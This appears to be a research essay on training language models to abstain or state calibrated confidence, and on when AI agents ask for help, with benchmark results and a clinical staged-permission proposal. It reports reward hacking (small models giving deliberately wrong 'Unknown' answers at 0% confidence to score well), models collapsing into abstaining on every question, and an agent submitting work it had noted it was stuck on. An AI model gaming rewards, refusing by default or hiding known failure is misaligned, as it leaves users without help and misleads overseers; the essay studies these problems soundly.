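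Mohamadi and colleagues then combined the models in a chain. The most cautious model tries a problem first, and if it abstains, a bolder one tries. The chain got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right and 10.0% wrong, using 1.6 attempts per problem on average. This is only slightly better than the model trained without a penalty, because that model comes last in the chain and almost never abstains. Without it, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered.

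### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead train one model to state its confidence and let each user decide how much is enough. Weather forecasters do something similar when they publish a chance of rain and leave people to decide whether to take an umbrella. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), combines a mark for being right with the Brier score. With *o* for the outcome (1 or 0) and *p* for the stated confidence, as before, the model receives:

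Reward = *o* − (*o* − *p*)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *q*. Its average reward is then *q*², so it also gains from getting more answers right.

The balance between rewarding correct answers and rewarding accurate confidence matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards. A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers and stating 0% confidence. If the reward adds one point for a correct answer but subtracts twice the Brier score, a model that states its true probability *q* of being right earns *q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*) on average. This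 is negative whenever *q* is below 50%, so on those questions the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

Small models learned to exploit this. The table shows how often Alibaba's small model Qwen 2.5 3B was correct after training on questions with some of their source documents removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
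| Right answers only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Right answers plus Brier (RLCR's formula) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Right answers plus double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier part of the reward was doubled, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, where giving up increased the reward most. Some models trained with flawed rewards replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. These models can look well calibrated because their answers are wrong and their confidence is zero. Developers therefore have to check accuracy as well as calibration. The same reward did much less damage on one set of mathematics problems, so testing on a single subject could miss the fault.

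Even a sound reward can penalize one kind of error more than another. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In most of their experiments, models trained with the first set of rewards were less overconfident.

### One model for many thresholds

A model could also take its threshold from the user and decide for itself whether to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early attempt in which researchers drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it and the matching penalty in the prompt, and scored the answer accordingly. The attempt failed because the trained model's abstention and error rates stayed about the same whatever threshold it was given.

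*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine training step. After subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score, the usual method divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. The table shows the effect on a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions.

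| Penalty | Score for wrong / abstaining | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 0 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −1 / +1 |
| 9 | −9 / 0 | −4.5 / +4.5 | −1 / +1 |

The last column is the same for both penalties, so making the penalty for an error nine times as large gave the model no more incentive to be careful. The size of the penalty still mattered in groups that included right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

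RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. This creates another problem, because a threshold of 99% implies a penalty of 99, and a few such questions could outweigh everything else the model is learning. RLEC therefore scales down all the marks for a question, by more when the threshold is higher. This scaling doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. The method begins training with the full penalties, so that the model learns to tell thresholds apart, then phases in the scaling to keep training stable.

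After training, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstained more often as the threshold rose. Between thresholds of 10% and 90%, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it did about as well as a model trained only to answer correctly, so it was not abstaining more because it had lost ability.

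An accuracy of 81% is still well short of a 90% target. The model did worst on obscure facts. On a newer version of SimpleQA, it got only 5% of the questions right when forced to answer. Its accuracy on that test fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, almost the same shortfall as the model trained only to be right. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better there. He and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks the facts can solve few questions, so there are few for caution to separate from the rest.

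Leaving out the division does not seem to be enough by itself. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also left it out but used fully scaled-down marks throughout. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions their model answered by only 2 percentage points. The drop was about as large in a comparison model whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Similarly, He and colleagues found that their model failed to distinguish between thresholds if they scaled the marks down fully from the start.

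### Why training can end in constant abstention

A penalty can also teach a model to stop answering. When Mohamadi and colleagues set the penalty at 20 for a set of logic puzzles, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but this later fell to about 10%.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied this collapse in a maze. A small program earned 1 point for reaching the goal, nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time, and a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square that was easy to reach.

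Suppose the program can solve 20% of mazes at first and earns 0.4 points for retreating. Trying earns 0.2 points on average, so retreating is the better choice for now and training makes it more common. But the program can learn to solve mazes only by trying them, so as it retreats more often, it has fewer successes to learn from. Once it retreats in every attempt in a group, the attempts all score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. The program then stops improving, even if it could have learned to solve most of the mazes, much like a medical trainee whose supervisor takes over whenever the trainee admits doubt.

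Adjusting the reward for retreating helped only within a narrow range. At a reward of 0.3 or above, the program soon retreated every time, and at 0.1 it almost never retreated. At 0.2 it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving.

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, changes what training tries to maximize. If *c* is the value of giving up safely, between 0 and 1, training maximizes:

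(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training on the logarithm of the success probability therefore strongly pushes a model that has almost stopped succeeding to try again, whereas in ordinary training that push fades.

This has a drawback, because a model that maximizes the formula will sometimes answer questions below the threshold. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the model has a 50% chance of being right if it answers. Under ordinary marking it should always abstain, but the GracefulRL formula is highest when it answers 40% of the time, which gives it a 20% chance of success and a 20% chance of error. Some risky attempts are useful practice during training, but a user may not want them afterwards.

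Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with prompts that asked for five degrees of caution, then tested it on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. When told always to attempt an answer, the model got 79.1% of the problems wrong. When told to be careful and avoid guessing, it got 8.9% wrong, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. It must therefore have solved roughly 18% of the problems and abstained on nearly three-quarters when told to be careful. About two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, so a user who needed 90% accuracy still could not rely on them.

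The loss of right answers was small partly because the model could solve only about a fifth of the test problems, so most of the answers it gave up were wrong. Mohamadi's model could solve nearly nine-tenths of its problems, and it lost far more right answers by being cautious. On the same problems, though, GracefulRL got more answers right for a given number of errors than an RLCR model whose low-confidence answers the researchers discarded.

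The method also worked on a task with many steps. In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. A model trained only to win won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%. It took more risks towards the end, when playing safe would bring no reward. With *c* at 0.5, a model trained with GracefulRL won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led the model into positions where winning was easier. A model trained by an ordinary method with the same reward for safe play never hit a mine, but it also won no games.

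### Training an agent to predict failure

An agent partway through a long task could use its confidence to decide whether to continue. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, at every step, its chance of eventually completing a household task in a text-based game. The agent attempted each training task six times. Training rewarded it for success and scored each confidence statement against the outcome of that attempt, using a Brier-type score.

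The agent became much better calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. But much of this improvement came from learning that it usually fails, and its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts take more steps, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that always reported 6% confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated without helping its supervisor.

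The agent's confidence did become more informative in one respect. The agent succeeded in 20% of attempts overall. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards. The improvement was visible at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent's early confidence was higher in the successful attempt about 61% of the time before training and between 59% and 66% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. There was no detectable change. The agent had learned which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. A supervisor could use its confidence to decide which tasks to give it, but not when to interrupt it.

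This may result from the training method. If all six attempts at a task fail, the agent learns from each confidence statement only that the task is hard. It can learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with mixed results. The comparison also used at most 13 tasks with mixed results both before and after training, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. In a second text game, the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

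### Is training better than a simple filter?

Training a model to abstain takes time and can go wrong, so it should be compared with methods that don't require such training. Terven and colleagues made this comparison using Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Their filter had the original model answer each question and then judge whether its answer was true. They used 500 other questions to convert this judgement into a probability that the answer was true, and showed the answer only if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

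The developers also trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, to recognize right answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers. The original model still wrote the answers, and the selector decided which to show. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85% for two sets of trivia questions. The developers used only the first set, TriviaQA, for training and adjustment.

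| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
| Filter | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning scored lower than the simple filter after penalties for errors, and its results varied considerably between training runs. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took 24 hours of computing, and the three selector runs took 2 hours.

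This is a weak test of reinforcement learning in general. Each run used only 504 questions and the kind of marks that had failed in He and colleagues' experiments. Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained for longer, found that their method beat an RLCR-style model with a confidence cut-off whenever errors carried a penalty. But the selector's success suggests that a model does not need to judge its own answers while writing them.

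### Small models, answer keys and new subjects

The question-answering models trained in these studies have between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading commercial models. A larger model's confidence may be more accurate before this training, which would make abstention easier to teach. Leading models can abstain on most of the questions they would get wrong, as Google's Gemini 4 models do. But Google may have used other training methods, so it is unclear whether the methods in these studies would produce the same result.

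All the methods need a way to check the outcome. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and a program can tell when a player hits a mine. Even trivia answers can be marked incorrectly. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 that the marking program had counted as errors only because the wording differed from the official answer. The 150 were not a random sample, so the true rate of marking errors is probably different. But a model that loses marks for right answers may learn to treat them as uncertain. For legal advice or a treatment plan, there may be no agreed answer to mark against. Arora and colleagues did not test agents that write software or carry out long tasks. Such agents would also need to undo their unfinished work before stopping.

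The evidence on whether this training carries over to new subjects is mixed. Arora's model, trained only on mathematics, also became more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other subjects when told to be careful. Its score for abstaining on the right questions was 0.47 out of 1 at a fairly bold setting and 0.68 at the most careful one. An ordinary model of the same size scored 0.59. Mohamadi's medical models also kept their trade-off between errors and abstention on a second medical test.

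The results were worse on Terven's second set of trivia questions. The selector was still better than the filter at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Every method in the table scored below zero on them, so a model that never answered would have done better. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that their models' resolution carried over to new subjects better than their calibration did. A developer who moves a model to a new subject may therefore be able to keep the training but will have to recheck the threshold, just as Clark, the imaginary resident, would need a different correction after moving to an easier clinic.

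## Staged permission and requests for help in AI agents

People who give AI agents long tasks need the agents to ask for help when the work becomes too difficult, just as a senior doctor relies on a resident to call. Developers have written down when an agent should stop and ask, and researchers have begun to measure whether agents do.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how it should behave, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. The document says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity", but it warns against asking "clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". Claude should therefore judge when to ask for help, as a resident must judge when to call a supervisor.

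Neither the constitution nor the lawyers' duty of competence sets a confidence threshold for asking for help. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but accept that rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences or when judgement may be unreliable. Hospitals use must-call lists for similar reasons.

They also want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop partway through. They mainly mean doubts about whether a task is right, but the advice also applies to doubts about ability. An agent that gives up halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable.

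OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) used wrong medication dosages as an example of a model understanding a task but carrying it out badly, and recommended, among other things, that models express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two relevant additions. In September 2025 the company added a principle that agents should keep to an agreed scope, like a consultant with a client, and should minimize and disclose irreversible actions. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

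The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But in *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling the side effects, rather than ask about every gap.

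Deciding which gaps an agent may fill is the hard part. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new spec similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes, so the spec and the constitution are evidence of what developers want, not of what agents do.

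### Do agents ask when they need to?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks that an agent cannot finish without asking questions, half in programming and half in writing database queries. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. One database task, for example, is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, which gives the missing information if the question is about one of these gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

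The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
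| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The agents missed many of the gaps, and many of their questions were unnecessary. Success fell so far partly because an agent had to fill every gap. An agent with a 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

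Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it had only the written request, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Most gaps became visible only during the work, as the difficulties of an operation often do, so raising concerns before starting would not have solved the problem.

Some agents did not notice the gaps, while others noticed they were stuck and carried on. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Kshetrapal found the same split in interviews with medical trainees.

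The benchmark tests only whether an agent asks for missing information, not whether it recognizes a task it lacks the skill to do. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the question isn't about one of the planned gaps. And since every task has gaps, the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when the instructions are complete.

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. Each relevant question earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end, the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. If *p* is the chance that a question is relevant, its immediate expected reward is:

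0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.4*p* − 0.1

Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever *p* is above 25%, and the final reward lowers that threshold further. The training led the model to find a larger share of the gaps, ask a larger proportion of relevant questions, and solve more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. That is encouraging, but the researchers tested the model on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

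Newer models still ask many needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

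Some of the 53% may have been useful confirmations. Agents asked a question in 78% of runs when the user had asked to review an action first, compared with 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group were to confirm the action.

Even a good question did not always help. When agents doing information tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Like the pupil barrister in *Ayinde*, an agent needs someone who will answer its questions properly.

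People also have limited time to answer agents' questions. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each agent asks four questions an hour, and each answer takes three minutes. Each hour's questions would take two hours to answer. If only a quarter of the questions are necessary and the agents ask only those, answering them would take 30 minutes of each hour, and the person could supervise all ten agents.

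*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, do other parts of the task or ask a person. Once the agent has finished everything else, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have failed. The paper also finds that an agent with more other work to do may have reason to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep busy while it waits for an answer. Asking sooner makes more demands on the supervisor, so the right time for one agent to ask depends on how many others are waiting for the same person.

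### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. Users can turn on automatic approval.

New users gave Claude full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, much as a senior doctor moves from direct to indirect supervision.

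Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic gives these common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
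| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these reasons is that the task was beyond Claude's ability, though some such cases may fall within these categories or the remaining 8%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and Claude should probably have asked for help in some of those cases.

These figures measure how often Claude stops, but not whether it stops at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that product features may affect the results. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

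Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Entrustment is meant to work this way, with supervision falling as results improve. But individual users relied on their own experience to decide how much to trust Claude, without an agreed standard of evidence.

### Permission for one task at a time

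Askell and Carlsmith expect Anthropic to give Claude more autonomy as research and better tools make it easier to trust, but they do not specify what evidence would justify each step. Proposals for clinical AI are more concrete. In January 2025, US congressman David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system prescribe drugs if a state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. Eric Bressman and colleagues argue in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for licensing clinical AI in roughly the way doctors and nurses are licensed.

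In January 2026, Politico reported that Utah was using staged permission to let the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews routine prescriptions. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could renew drugs in that class without a doctor. Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is evidence of accuracy in urgent care rather than in renewing prescriptions, and it does not show whether the system refers cases to a doctor when it would otherwise get them wrong.

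Two hundred and fifty reviews can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none.

A hospital could treat an AI that drafts prescriptions like a surgical resident, with separate permission for each kind of drug. At first a doctor would approve every draft. Later the AI might renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets without approval, while a doctor still checked every prescription for a blood thinner. To justify that step, the hospital would need to know how often the AI is right and whether it refers the cases it would get wrong to a doctor.

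Suppose the hospital tests the AI on 10,000 past cases with agreed answers, and lets it draft a prescription or refer the case to a doctor. The testers also make it draft prescriptions for the cases it refers, to see which referrals were necessary. Then the developer releases a new version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts in all 10,000 cases | 200 | 120 |
| Cases referred to a doctor | 600 | 200 |
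| Wrong drafts among the referred cases | 150 | 40 |
| Wrong drafts not referred | 50 of 9,400 (0.5%) | 80 of 9,800 (0.8%) |

The new version makes far fewer mistakes but refers fewer of them, so more mistakes would reach patients. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would welcome the upgrade. This problem rarely arises with residents, because a resident is still the same person after earning permission, while a developer can replace a model overnight.

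Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses. A resident who forgets to lower doses for patients with kidney disease endangers their own patients, but colleagues may not share the habit. If an AI with the same fault writes 100,000 prescriptions and 2% of them need the lower dose, it could give 2,000 patients too much. Askell and Carlsmith cite this repetition of errors across conversations as a reason for caution. But once someone finds the fault, the developer may be able to correct every copy at once.

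The hospital can also look for such faults before any patient is at risk. It could give the AI 3,000 cases of kidney disease in a day, far more than a resident could treat during training. If the AI made no errors, the hospital could be reasonably confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 0.1%. But the cases must resemble real work. If every file includes a recent kidney test, the AI never has to notice that one is missing. Some files should omit the test, as Trinh's tasks omit information, so the hospital can see whether the AI asks for it.

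Evidence from supervised use has a different weakness. A doctor who has approved hundreds of good drafts may begin to approve them without much thought, and a long record of approvals would then be weak evidence of the AI's competence. To get an independent comparison, the hospital could have doctors write their own prescriptions for a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's drafts, though this would take more time.

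When a new version arrives, the hospital could rerun all these tests and have doctors approve every draft until the new version passes. This would sometimes delay a better model, and patients would still be affected by mistakes that the new version would have avoided. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly the hospital can repeat the tests and how often new versions are worse at referring difficult cases.
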